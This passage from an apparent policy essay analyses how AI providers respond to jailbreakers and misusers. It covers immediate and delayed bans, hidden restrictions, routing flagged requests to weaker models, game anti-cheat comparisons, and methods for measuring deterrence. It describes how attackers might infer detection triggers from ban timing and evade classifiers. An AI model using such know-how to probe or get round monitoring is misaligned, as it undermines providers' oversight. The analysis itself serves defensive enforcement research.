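Worldwide attacks fell by 20% to 40% after the first wave, but the effect lasted about six weeks at most, and the second wave made little difference. Some operators left the business, but attacks recovered, so many customers had presumably found another service or gone back to an old one. The police were also removing suppliers, whereas an AI provider that bans Daniel leaves every other supplier open to him.

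Some attackers don't need to move to another model after a ban because they already use several. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, an OpenAI report on misuse the company has stopped, notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Its evidence includes the case of a Chinese influence operation. Banning such a group removes one of its tools, but the company that bans it may never learn how well the group's other models replaced the one it lost.

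Companies can make switching harder by sharing information about abuse. Anthropic says it passes technical indicators of copying campaigns to other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. Sharing the names of banned individuals would go much further, but it would also spread mistakes. A security researcher wrongly banned by one company could lose access to all of them at once, and would have to appeal to companies that had never seen the original evidence.

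Suspending accounts still helps if only some of the banned users move to another service. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a provider bans 100 people who would all have succeeded in jailbreaking its model. Thirty give up and seventy switch to another model, where half of them succeed. The number of successes falls from 100 to 35. Suspension would achieve nothing only if everyone switched and the alternative worked just as well.

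### Models that no provider can take away

Open-weight models come closest to meeting both conditions. Anyone can download and run them on their own hardware, where no company can suspend the user. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) estimated from benchmark scores that the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The research group Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

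Critics can argue that suspension is therefore pointless, and in Daniel's case they are largely right. Password stealers are an old kind of program, so he doesn't need the newest model to write one. A ban might delay him by an afternoon while he sets up a downloaded model. Larger open-weight models need hardware that he probably doesn't own, but he could rent access from a hosting company, which could also suspend him if it noticed what he was doing.

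The argument is weaker when an attacker needs something that only the newest models can do. If a closed model can find a type of security flaw that older models miss, and open-weight models are six months behind, software companies have six months to find and fix those flaws first. Suspensions help preserve that lead only if criminals can't get back in with another cheap account. Once open-weight models catch up, the lead on that skill is gone, although closed models may be ahead on other skills by then.

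Delay is less useful against someone planning a biological weapon. A person prepared to spend a year on it can wait three months for a better downloadable model, and those months reduce the danger only if defenders use them, for instance to improve the screening of orders for hazardous materials. Neither lag was measured on biological weapons work. A model that scores almost as well on general benchmarks could be just as good or much worse at helping a novice with a failed experiment.

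Suspensions may also lengthen the lag. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is one of the companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude. Anthropic claims that rapid progress at such companies depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. It has a commercial interest in that claim and gives no measurement of the effect. But if it is right, making fraudulent accounts harder to get would slow improvement in the models that suspended users can switch to.

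The provider also can't see what a user does after switching to a downloaded model. That hardly matters with a hobbyist, but a lone actor's conversations may be the only warning anyone gets. If reviewers think a user might be dangerous, then before suspending the account they should decide whether to contact the police. In some cases it may be safer to block the dangerous help and keep the account open briefly while they find out more.

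## Delayed bans and reduced service

Once a provider has decided to suspend Daniel, it can do so immediately, wait, or leave his account open and reduce his service without telling him. Users learn from an immediate, visible sanction that misuse has consequences, but an attacker also learns which action the provider detected.

### What an immediate ban gives away

Suppose Daniel plans to try a different jailbreak each day for ten days. The model would refuse all ten, but only the fourth would trigger the separate system that decides on suspensions. If the provider suspends him immediately, he can be fairly sure that something about the fourth attempt caused it, because the first three brought only refusals.

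Now suppose the provider waits for a random period of one to fourteen days, and the ban arrives on day 11. Daniel has no reason to suspect any one of his ten attempts more than the others. The delay has to be random, because if it were fixed, he could trace the ban to the fourth attempt once he worked out the delay's length.

The delay that preserved this secrecy also let Daniel make six more attempts after the provider detected him. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, those six gave him about a 6% chance of success. If he is a curious student, he may also not connect the ban with something he typed a week earlier, and so learn little from it.

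Delaying a ban also makes each account last longer. The table adds a fixed delay to the earlier example with $200 accounts and assumes Daniel makes ten attempts a day. The last column gives the success rate at which he would again have to spend $3,965.

| Delay before the ban | Accounts lost before first success | Expected spending | Success rate needed to offset the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | $3,965 | 1% |
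| One day | 6.2 | $1,243 | 0.33% |
| One week | 0.9 | $183 | 0.07% |

A week's delay is therefore worthwhile against Daniel only if the missing information makes his attempts about fifteen times less likely to succeed. That is a lot to expect, especially when he already knows that the model refused him. If the model answered and a slower check caught the problem afterwards, the delay hides more, because Daniel will think his method is safe, but he will also have the answer.

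### Hiding the response on Facebook

Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, describe how the company defended its users against phishing, spam and fake accounts. In March 2011 the system was checking 25 billion actions a day. The paper divides the contest between attackers and defenders into four phases:

1. Attack: the attacker is active and Facebook hasn't noticed.
2. Detect: Facebook has noticed but is still preparing its response.
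3. Defense: the response is working, and the attacker doesn't yet know why the attack is failing.
4. Mutate: the attacker has realised and is changing the attack, which starts the cycle again.

Attackers do their damage in the first two phases, so Facebook tried to shorten those and lengthen the others.

In one case, phishers took over accounts and sent messages with predictable subject lines to the owners' friends. When Facebook filtered these, the phishers disguised the text with punctuation and images. Facebook then used other signals, including users' spam reports and the IP addresses the messages came from. To get around that, the phishers needed networks of other people's computers, which are harder to get than a new subject line. Detecting features that are hard to change lengthens the Mutate phase.

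Facebook lengthened the Defense phase by hiding its response. A suspected phisher could still see the messages he had sent, but the intended victims couldn't, so he might waste hours on messages that nobody would read.

This response was hidden but not delayed. Stein and colleagues put speed ahead of accuracy. They would rather respond today to an attack affecting 1,000 users, with a 2% false-positive rate, than respond tomorrow to one affecting 100,000, with a 1% rate. They also point out that a fake account is worth less to an attacker if Facebook catches it early, which is a reason not to leave such accounts running.

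Facebook could act quickly and secretly because the harm happened to someone other than the attacker. A chatbot sends its harmful answer to the attacker, who will notice if it doesn't arrive. The provider can only give the answer, refuse, or give something less useful.

Facebook was more open with people it thought might change. It deleted fake accounts, but it taught real users who sent friend requests to strangers how to use the site properly, and reported that the teaching had a substantial effect. Facebook employees wrote the paper, which doesn't measure how much longer attackers took to adapt when Facebook hid its response.

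### Delayed bans in online games

Valve, which runs the game store Steam, routinely delays bans for cheating. Its *Goals and methodology*, a guide for game developers, explains that the company wants penalties to be strong and cheaters to be unsure which cheats it can detect. Its anti-cheat system, VAC, scans players' computers for known cheating software. When it finds any, it marks the player's account for a ban that takes effect a few days later. Banned players can no longer join protected servers for that game, and anyone can see the ban on their profiles. To return, they need a new Steam account and another copy of the game.

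On its help page for players, *I've been VAC banned*, Valve also refuses to name the program that caused a ban. The page describes bans as permanent and non-negotiable, although Valve removes any it finds to be mistaken.

A delay can also let a company catch many people with one piece of evidence. According to PC Gamer's *Valve lured 40,000 Dota cheaters into a trap before banning them*, Valve learned that some Dota 2 players were using software to read information the game normally hid. It released an update containing data that the game would never read in normal play, so reading it was a sign of cheating. Valve then announced more than 40,000 permanent bans at once. If it had banned each account on detection, the first few bans could have warned the other cheaters.

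Valve reported the figure itself, and a count of banned accounts can't show how many of the players came back. The trap did produce better evidence than a chatbot provider usually has, because an honest player's game would not normally read that data, while security researchers have many legitimate reasons to ask for an exploit.

Although Valve delays some bans, it cancels a Counter-Strike 2 match as soon as its live detection finds a cheater, according to Valve Developer Community's *Valve Anti-Cheat*. This alerts the cheater but spares the other players the rest of a ruined match.

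Valve keeps secret what it detected and when, but it doesn't hide the anti-cheat system itself. In *Anti-cheat and Game Bans*, Valve tells developers to warn customers that anti-cheat measures exist and to explain clearly, inside the game, why a banned player can't join. A player who has lost access knows that he has been banned for cheating.

### Separate matches, weaker play and hardware bans

A game company can also let cheaters keep playing where they do less harm. Valve lets developers offer unprotected servers, which banned players can still join. Activision, which publishes Call of Duty, may secretly do something similar. A footnote in *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) mentions posts on cheating forums suggesting that Activision's anti-cheat system, Ricochet, puts suspected cheaters into "low trust" matches. These posts are weak evidence, since players can only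 guess why they got a particular match.

Activision has described measures that weaken a detected cheater during a match. One reduces the damage his shots do to other players, and another makes those players invisible to him. The company says keeping him in the game also lets it collect information about his cheat.

These measures protect other players immediately, so the ban can wait. They probably hide the detection less well, because a cheater whose opponents have vanished will soon realise something is wrong. Activision's descriptions of the measures are not independent evidence that cheaters learn more slowly or give up.

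Hardware bans target people who would otherwise open another account. The company records serial numbers from parts of the player's computer and bans that computer as well as the account. Collins and colleagues argue that this makes developing a cheat riskier, since each failed test could get the developer's machine banned. In tests in late 2023, they found that Ricochet didn't impose hardware bans. A chatbot provider would find hardware bans harder to apply, because a website has access to much less information about a computer than an installed game does.

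### Stronger defences and the price of cheats

Collins and colleagues, most of them at the University of Birmingham, also provide the best independent numbers. They ran 14 experiments on 11 popular shooting games, trying techniques that cheats rely on, and ranked the games by how well they blocked or punished those techniques. They then collected prices from 21 websites that sell cheats and spent 37 days monitoring nine sites that posted whether each cheat was working.

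Cheats for games with stronger defences cost more (a correlation of 0.948, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship) and worked less of the time (−0.765). A game's popularity had almost no relationship with the price of its cheats (−0.101).

| Game | Strength of defences | Average share of the time its cheats worked |
|---|---|---|
| Valorant | Top group | 50% |
| Fortnite | Top group | 70% |
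| Call of Duty: Warzone | Middle group | 72% |
| Counter-Strike 2 | Bottom group | 86% |
| Battlefield 1 | Bottom group | 98% |

Eleven games are a small sample, and something else about a game could affect both its defences and its cheat prices. The sellers also chose what to post about whether their cheats worked. Still, a correlation that high is hard to dismiss, and a plausible explanation is that better defences make cheats more work to build and maintain.

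Strong defences didn't end cheating. For every game except Rainbow 6 Siege, at least one cheat worked throughout the monitoring. Collins and colleagues estimate that the 80 websites in their wider survey had between 30,000 and 174,000 customers a month. After one update to The Finals, five cheats went offline for two to seven days, which corresponds to the Mutate phase in Facebook's terms.

None of this shows that delaying a ban helps. The study measured the overall strength of the defences, and the highest-ranked games mostly relied on blocking a technique immediately. Valve's games, which use delayed bans, ranked near the bottom. That comparison is unfair to Valve, though, because VAC looks for known cheats and the researchers tested it with their own code. The study also left out defences that run on the game company's servers.

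The comparison with chatbots is imperfect. A game runs on the cheater's computer, so the company has to inspect a machine he controls. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025) notes that the most effective systems do this with "rootkit-like privileges", the deep access that some malicious software seeks. An AI provider runs the model on its own servers and can see every request without intruding on anyone's computer. But a cheat program is much clearer evidence of misuse than a suspicious sentence.

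### Stricter refusals and weaker models

OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary in cybersecurity to accounts it rates as higher-risk, which is the nearest AI equivalent to weakening a cheater's play. Its monitoring systems also now consider more context for these users, which should help detect misuse spread across requests that look harmless individually.

For biology, OpenAI describes a similar boundary that it can enable "in high-risk scenarios", and reports a safe-completion score of 0.977 with it on. At the normal boundary, the model scored 0.998 on severe misuse and 0.970 on dual-use requests. The stricter boundary covers a wider set of requests, which makes its test different, so a score below 0.998 doesn't necessarily mean it is worse at preventing severe misuse.

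OpenAI gives no matching figure for how many harmless requests the model refuses at the stricter boundary. That number matters most to a biologist or security engineer whose account the company has misjudged. OpenAI's description of the boundary also doesn't mention telling users when it applies to them. A user can see a refusal but may not know that the same model would have answered someone else.

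*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, June 2026) announced another form of reduced service, in which Fable 5's launch safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. The switch depended on the request, so it could affect a user with no past violations. When Anthropic later redeployed Fable 5 and explained its cybersecurity classifiers in more detail, it described them as blocking requests and didn't mention a weaker model.

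Sending a request to a weaker model makes sense if only the strongest model has the dangerous capability. Anthropic wants to prevent Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find. A weaker model could still help with simpler flaws, so a defender whose request the classifier wrongly flagged would get some help instead of a refusal.

If the provider tells her that a weaker model checked her code, she can get a second opinion or apply for verified access. If it doesn't, she may ship the code believing that the best available model found nothing wrong, in which case an open refusal would have been safer for her.

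### Arguments for and against secret restrictions

Secrecy is most useful against organised groups. The operators of the account networks that copied Claude replaced banned accounts quickly, and a visible restriction on one account could have led them to change how they ran the rest. A provider that waits can trace linked accounts and ban them together, much as Valve did. It can also use the time to check its evidence, which protects innocent users. Secrecy can't expose attacks that nobody has used yet. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* hypothesises that some people are saving their best jailbreaks for more capable AI, based on a simple model without data on attackers.

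However, a secret restriction deters nobody and deceives paying customers. If the provider quietly gave a weaker model to everyone flagged in the earlier base-rate example, twelve or thirteen innocent people would get worse service for every attacker, many of them while paying full price. Once the practice became known, other customers would have reason to wonder whether a poor answer was an ordinary mistake or a hidden punishment.

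Users can't appeal a restriction they don't know about, and without appeals the provider would lose one of its main ways of finding its own errors. Valve can handle bans with little discussion because its evidence is a match with known cheating software, and if a detection rule is faulty, it can reverse every ban the rule caused. A chatbot provider, however, often needs the user to explain what a request was for.

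Deliberately giving false answers would be worse than delaying a ban or reducing service. It might waste an attacker's time, but a nurse flagged by mistake could act on a false answer about a drug. A provider that wants to withhold help should refuse, or give a weaker answer that it believes to be true.

Valve's practice suggests a reasonable compromise for AI providers. A provider could say publicly that it restricts some accounts and tell each user when a restriction applies, but keep the exact signals that trigger it secret. For most people, the notice should be as specific as the warning to Daniel. If a user seems to be systematically testing the detector, the provider could leave out the date of the flagged request.

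Some investigations need complete secrecy for a while. In those cases, a senior reviewer should have to approve the restriction, and it should end on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Afterwards, the provider should tell the user what it did, unless that would endanger someone or interfere with a police investigation.

### When a provider shouldn't wait

The case for delay applies only to punishing the account. It doesn't justify letting the model keep giving dangerous help in the meantime.

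A provider also should not wait to act on an account when someone is already being hurt or soon could be. If an AI agent is breaking into a hospital's network, the provider should stop it at once, even though its operator will learn something from the intervention. A credible threat to someone's life needs immediate human review and possibly a call to the police. If a thief is using a stolen account, each day of delay exposes the owner's conversations and adds false evidence to the owner's record.

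For automated attacks, the provider should measure the delay before a ban by the number of attempts it allows. Even if only one attempt in 10,000 works, a program that makes 1,000 attempts in an hour has almost a 10% chance of at least one success in that time.

Against a slower attacker, a provider could tighten the model's refusals immediately and delay only the ban. If Daniel makes ten attempts a day and each has a 1% chance of success, a week's delay gives him about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. If the stricter refusals cut the success rate to 0.1% per attempt, his chance falls to about 7%. He may notice that the model has become less helpful and guess why, but the provider has still prevented most of the harm the delay would have allowed.

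## Measuring whether the responses deter misuse

Suppose a provider suspends 100 accounts that together made 1,000 flagged requests a month. The next month it finds only 200 flagged requests it can trace to the same people, and announces that suspension cut misuse by 80%.

Some of those people may have stopped. Others may have come back on new accounts that the provider hasn't recognised, moved to another company's model, or learned to word their requests so that the classifiers miss them. The provider's count falls by the same amount in every case.

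Some would also have stopped without a suspension. A provider acts when an account's score is at its highest, and a better month tends to follow an unusually bad one. Daniel might have finished his program or lost interest. To measure the suspension's effect, the provider needs to know how similar people behaved when it didn't suspend them.

### What users do after a refusal

As of December 2026, no public experiment appears to have compared graduated responses with refusals alone on real jailbreakers. The closest direct evidence is about what people do in the minutes after an ordinary refusal.

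Because chatbots' answers are partly random, the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this randomness to compare users who were refused with users who were answered. The study covered 15 models in two public collections of conversations and included only opening messages that a moderation system had scored as at least slightly risky. It measured whether the user sent another message.

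Thirteen combinations of model and collection had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue, and in the other six it had no clear effect. Adjusting for what people had asked changed the estimates a great deal. For example, users of the model Koala-13b were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal in the raw data, but only 3 points less likely when Kireyev compared similar requests.

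Of the users who continued after a refusal, 58% retried or rephrased the request and another 20% escalated to jailbreak-style tactics. After the model had answered, only 6.5% used such tactics.

A refusal alone therefore seems to make some people give up, while a persistent group keeps trying. But Kireyev measured single conversations, so a user who left may have started again in a new chat. The threshold for classifying a message as risky was also low, so many of those who gave up may have wanted something harmless.

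*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Users were about 1.6 times as likely to challenge an answer, relative to accepting it, after a refusal in WildChat, one of the collections Kireyev used, and 2.4 times as likely in another, ShareChat. Challenging a refusal is not necessarily misuse, since a nurse with a legitimate question would do it too.

Other studies asked for people's opinions. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons in which users voted for the better of two answers. According to Kireyev, refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of these votes, compared with 36% for other answers. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites smaller studies in which people found brief, unexplained refusals more frustrating than refusals that gave information or suggested an alternative. These results don't show whether frustrated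 users give up or try harder.

The conversations may also be unrepresentative. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) finds that WildChat's users differ from those of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and warns against applying results from one platform to chatbot users in general. Most of the models date from 2023 to 2025, and current models refuse differently.

### Converting bans into lost time

A provider that lacks data on real attackers can pay people to imitate them. Clymer and colleagues built a method around this, using a hypothetical provider that checks customers' identities. They call the result a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level.

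Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Paid testers then try to get useful answers to as many of the requests as they can. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards.

The testers also have to avoid bans. As described earlier, a banned tester loses time instead of their account, and a second team sets the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks. Closing the accounts would leave the testers less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic.

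Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent getting round the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues deliberately make the testers' job easier than an attacker's. Testers can start with the easiest requests, for example, whereas someone building a weapon needs the answers in a particular order.

The next step is to work out how the lost time affects an attacker's chance of success. Clymer and colleagues use this relation:

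p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The symbols mean the following:

- r is the number of harmful requests the attacker has completed so far.
- Q is the number he would complete per day if the assistant had no safeguards, so r/Q is the number of days he would need for r requests.
- E(r) is the total extra time he needs to get round the safeguards for those r requests, including time lost to bans. It varies between attackers.
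- p_pre(t) is his chance of having succeeded after time t with an unprotected assistant.
- p_post(t) is the same chance when the assistant has safeguards.

For example, an attacker who completes two requests a day needs 30 days to complete 60. If the safeguards add 20 days, his chance of success after 50 days is the same as it would have been after 30 days without them, so the safeguards have delayed the project without making it less likely to succeed.

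Whether he waits depends on his patience. Experts therefore estimate f(t), the distribution of how long attackers are willing to spend. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, and the integral averages the chance of success over attackers with different amounts of patience. The provider calculates R with p_post, then again with p_none, the chance of success if it had not released the assistant at all. The difference is the "uplift", the harm that the assistant adds. (The paper's formula for the second calculation prints p_pre, apparently by mistake, since that would describe an unprotected assistant.)

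### When a delay stops someone

In a hypothetical group of 100 attackers, sixty will spend up to one month on a harmful project, thirty up to three months, and ten up to a year. The project takes two months with an unprotected assistant and six months without any assistant. For simplicity, anyone who spends the required time succeeds.

| Time added by safeguards | Total time needed | Attackers who can finish | Uplift, in successful attackers |
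|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months | 40 | 30 |
| One week | About 2¼ months | 40 | 30 |
| Two months | 4 months | 10 | 0 |
| Three months | 5 months | 10 | 0 |

Adding a week slows every attacker but stops none, because the thirty who would spend three months still have time to spare. Adding two months stops those thirty by pushing the project past their limit. A third month stops nobody else, because the remaining ten would carry on for a year. Added time reduces harm only when it pushes the project past some attacker's limit, and the earlier calculation of cost per success can't show by itself whether it does.

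The same example can show how a graduated response compares with refusals alone. Suppose refusals alone add a week of searching for jailbreaks, and the testers would have received seven bans during that search. If getting back in takes a day each time, the bans add a second week and all forty attackers can still finish. If it takes a week each time, the safeguards add eight weeks in total and only ten can finish. With the same detector and the same number of bans, the bans stop either thirty attackers or none, depending on how long it takes to get back in.

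The answer depends heavily on these limits, which nobody has observed. If the thirty would actually spend five months, adding two months would stop none of them. Clymer and colleagues base the distribution of limits on expert judgement, and call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation depends on six assumptions, which Clymer and colleagues say are partly false but can all be made cautious. The most important one here is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.

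The formula leaves out the fear of arrest. The hypothetical provider reports the worst offenders to the police, but a report adds no time to an attacker's project unless the police act on it. If an attacker gives up after a warning because he is afraid of arrest, the formula still counts him as continuing, because he has plenty of time left. Paid testers can't be used to measure this effect, because they know that nobody will arrest them.

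Another assumption is that the number of attempts per year, a, is fixed. Some people might never start if they expected a provider to report them, which would lower a without changing E(r). The method therefore measures friction, and deterrence in the strict sense would have to be added separately. Leaving it out makes a graduated response look less effective than it may be.

The method also doesn't separately measure what an attacker learns from a refusal. If refusals help testers find a jailbreak sooner, the curve reflects that in shorter times. But a novice might also learn from a refusal that he has hit on a dangerous method, and then pursue it elsewhere. And because testers learn immediately when they would have been banned, the test may underestimate how long the search would take under a provider that delays its bans.

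Clymer and colleagues also treat each attempt as independent, but one attacker can publish a jailbreak and lower E(r) for everyone who copies it. They partly address this by continuing the tests after release and simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level because attackers still needed time to carry out their projects, so a provider that could respond within a month would be quick enough.

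As the paper acknowledges, that margin disappears for harms that need only a few requests. Daniel's password stealer is one.

The uplift also depends on what p_none describes. If it describes a world without AI, the uplift will include harm that attackers could have done with another company's model. If it describes a world with those models, and one of them lets people finish the invented project in two and a half months, forty attackers will finish regardless of what this provider does. The provider's uplift is then zero, although the number of victims hasn't changed.

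### Randomising warnings and delays

Measuring fear of consequences requires real users who face them. A provider could randomly divide accounts it has flagged for lower-risk violations into three groups. The model would refuse harmful requests from all three. The first group would get only the refusal, the second would also get a warning, and the third would get a warning and a wait that grows longer with each refusal.

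Random assignment accounts for people who would have stopped anyway, since each group should contain about the same share of them. It also separates the effect of the warning from that of the wait, which a provider can't do if it introduces both on the same day.

*Reducing Sexual Predation and Victimization Through Warnings and Awareness among High-Risk Users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) reports a trial much like this on a Japanese chat app. A program predicted which players were likely to commit or suffer violations related to sexual grooming. Over 138 days in 2022, the app warned 12,842 high-risk players and did not warn 12,844 others. The warning said that their way of playing resembled that of people who had got into trouble, and repeated three rules.

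Violations fell among women for 12 weeks, but the effect on men was limited. An average could hide this difference, which matters particularly because the program had rated men as the higher risk. Takano and colleagues also checked whether the warnings reduced legitimate use and found that they did not. Over the following two weeks, warned and unwarned players used the app's chat functions on almost the same number of days.

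The app sent the same gentle message to likely offenders and likely victims, and most recipients hadn't broken a rule that day. A jailbreaker who has just received four refusals, by contrast, knows what he did, and the provider can threaten a specific consequence.

### Comparing accounts on either side of a threshold

A provider can't reasonably suspend people at random, but it can compare accounts just above and just below a threshold it already uses. In the earlier scoring example, an account goes to a human reviewer at 10 points. Someone with 10.1 points probably differs very little from someone with 9.9, so a sharp difference in their later behaviour is likely to come from being sent to review.

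Not everyone above the line will lose their account, and some below it will lose theirs for other reasons. Suppose crossing the line raises the chance of suspension from 20% to 70%, and the number of harmful answers over the next month falls by 0.1 per account. The provider divides the fall in harm by the rise in suspensions:

0.1 / (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.2

Each suspension caused by reaching 10 points therefore prevented an average of 0.2 harmful answers. This estimate is valid only if reaching 10 points affects behaviour through suspension alone, and if users can't hold their scores just below 10. The second condition is another reason to keep thresholds secret.

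*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied this method to 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's software scored each comment for violence and incitement, hid those above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one. It warned first-time offenders whose comments it deleted and suspended repeat offenders from posting for 24 hours.

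First-time offenders just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted in the next week. Deletion and a warning cut that by 0.12, or about half. The reduction in rule-breaking lasted at least 28 days. These users also posted less at first, but that drop was no longer clear by day 28. The sanction seems to have deterred them from breaking the rules without driving them away. Hiding a comment had no clear effect on its author's later behaviour.

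For repeat offenders, the fall in the first week was 0.11, almost the same as for first-time offenders. Because the two groups are different people, this similarity doesn't show whether the suspension added anything to the warning. To decide whether escalation is worthwhile, a provider would need to compare suspended repeat offenders with repeat offenders who got only a warning, which the study didn't do.

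Facebook's outcome measure also has the weakness described at the start. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, one of whom worked for Facebook's owner, counted comments that Facebook's systems had caught, so a user who learned to make threats less obviously would appear to have stopped. The method also provides little evidence about the most dangerous accounts, which are far above any threshold.

### Counting harm instead of flags

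A provider should count the harmful answers its model actually gave. It could randomly sample conversations from every group, including unflagged ones, and have reviewers check them without knowing which group each came from. It should also follow people to any new accounts it can identify.

The table gives invented results for two groups of 10,000 accounts.

| Outcome over 30 days | Refusals alone | Refusals and escalating waits | Change |
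|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged requests | 20,000 | 12,000 | −40% |
| Harmful answers on the original accounts | 500 | 350 | −30% |
| Harmful answers on new accounts the provider linked | 50 | 150 | +200% |
| All harmful answers found | 550 | 500 | −9% |
| Innocent users still active | 90% | 87% | −3 points |

A provider that looked only at flags would report a 40% improvement, but the real improvement is at most 9%. Even the 9% figure depends on how well the provider recognises people who return. If it misses half of the harmful answers on new accounts, the true totals are 600 with refusals alone and 650 with waits, which means the waits increased the number of harmful answers.

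The team that tests identity checks could help the provider estimate how many returning users it misses. If team members open 100 new accounts after mock bans and the provider recognises 50, a rough estimate is that it misses half of returning users. Real attackers may hide better or worse than the testers do.

Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, had no such links. They tested new warnings on Ahmia, a search engine for the anonymous Tor network, which showed a warning when someone searched for a banned term associated with child sexual abuse material. The share of warnings that led to a click on a help link rose from 8.7% to 15.7%, partly because of a new page layout. The share of searches that triggered a warning didn't detectably change.

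Ahmia keeps no lasting identifiers, so the data were daily totals. Ó Ciardha and colleagues couldn't tell whether the same people kept searching or whether some stopped and newcomers replaced them. More clicks on a help link are welcome, but they don't measure how many people stopped searching.

Measuring lost legitimate use needs equal care. Counting the innocent users who remain active is a crude measure, since some may stay but stop asking about anything sensitive. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), based on a survey of 53 people and interviews with 16, argues that refusals in mental-health conversations should be studied as experiences that extend beyond a single reply. A provider could ask a sample of wrongly flagged users what they had been trying to do, whether they managed it and how long it took.

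Misuse on other companies' models will remain invisible unless the companies pool their data.

### Spillovers between accounts

A randomised test assumes that what happens to one account doesn't affect another. Jailbreakers violate this assumption in several ways, some of which make the test overstate the deterrent effect and others understate it.

A user with an account in each group can switch to the one without waits. Suppose each group would otherwise make 1,000 harmful requests, and 100 of these move from the group with waits to the group without. The groups now make 900 and 1,100, so the waits appear to have cut misuse by 18%, although the total is still 2,000.

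Conversation between users can hide a real effect. If people who receive warnings discuss them on a forum, unwarned users may become more careful too, which will shrink the difference between the groups. The difference also shrinks if someone in the group without sanctions finds a jailbreak and shares it with everyone. On the Japanese app, warned and unwarned players could chat with each other, so a warned player who behaved better may also have protected unwarned players.

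After Facebook deleted a comment in a short thread, other people in the thread also broke the rules less often. An analysis of only the deleted comment's author would have missed that benefit.

The best remedy is to assign each cluster of accounts, such as those that share a payment card or belong to one organisation, to a single group. The provider can also warn a larger share of accounts in some regions than in others, and see whether unwarned users behave differently where warnings are common.

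A few very persistent users can easily dominate a study of persistence, and repeated observations of the same people provide less independent evidence than observations of different people. In Kireyev's data, refusals by GPT-3.5-turbo seemed to make users 8 percentage points more likely to continue, with a narrow margin of error. Once Kireyev allowed for the same people appearing repeatedly, the margin grew more than sixfold and the result could have been due to chance.

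### Limits on what a provider may test

Kireyev points out that a randomised test of refusals would require the model to answer risky requests it would normally refuse. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues raise a similar objection to randomising moderation, which would leave some harmful posts up and create a gap that malicious users could exploit. The test proposed here avoids the worst of these risks because the model refuses in every group and only the additional response varies.

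The experiment should exclude accounts that call for immediate action, such as those making credible threats. The provider also shouldn't withhold a warning from one group if it already has good evidence that warnings prevent serious harm.

The people in the test need protection too, since many will be innocent. Waits should be short enough to do little damage, everyone should be able to appeal, and someone outside the enforcement team should be able to stop the test. Asking people for consent would tell them they were being watched and change how they behaved. The provider could instead announce that it tests its enforcement measures, and publish the results even if they are disappointing.

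Finally, the test needs many accounts. Suppose 10% of accounts get at least one harmful answer in a month under refusals alone, and a warning would lower that to 8%. The provider would need about 3,200 accounts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the rates were 1% and 0.8%, it would need about 35,000 in each group, and more if it assigned accounts in clusters.

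A large provider could find that many hobbyists and curious users, but it will never find that many people planning a biological weapon, and it couldn't ethically experiment on them if it did. It will have to rely instead on how long testers take, the few known cases, and experts' guesses about how long such a person would keep trying.
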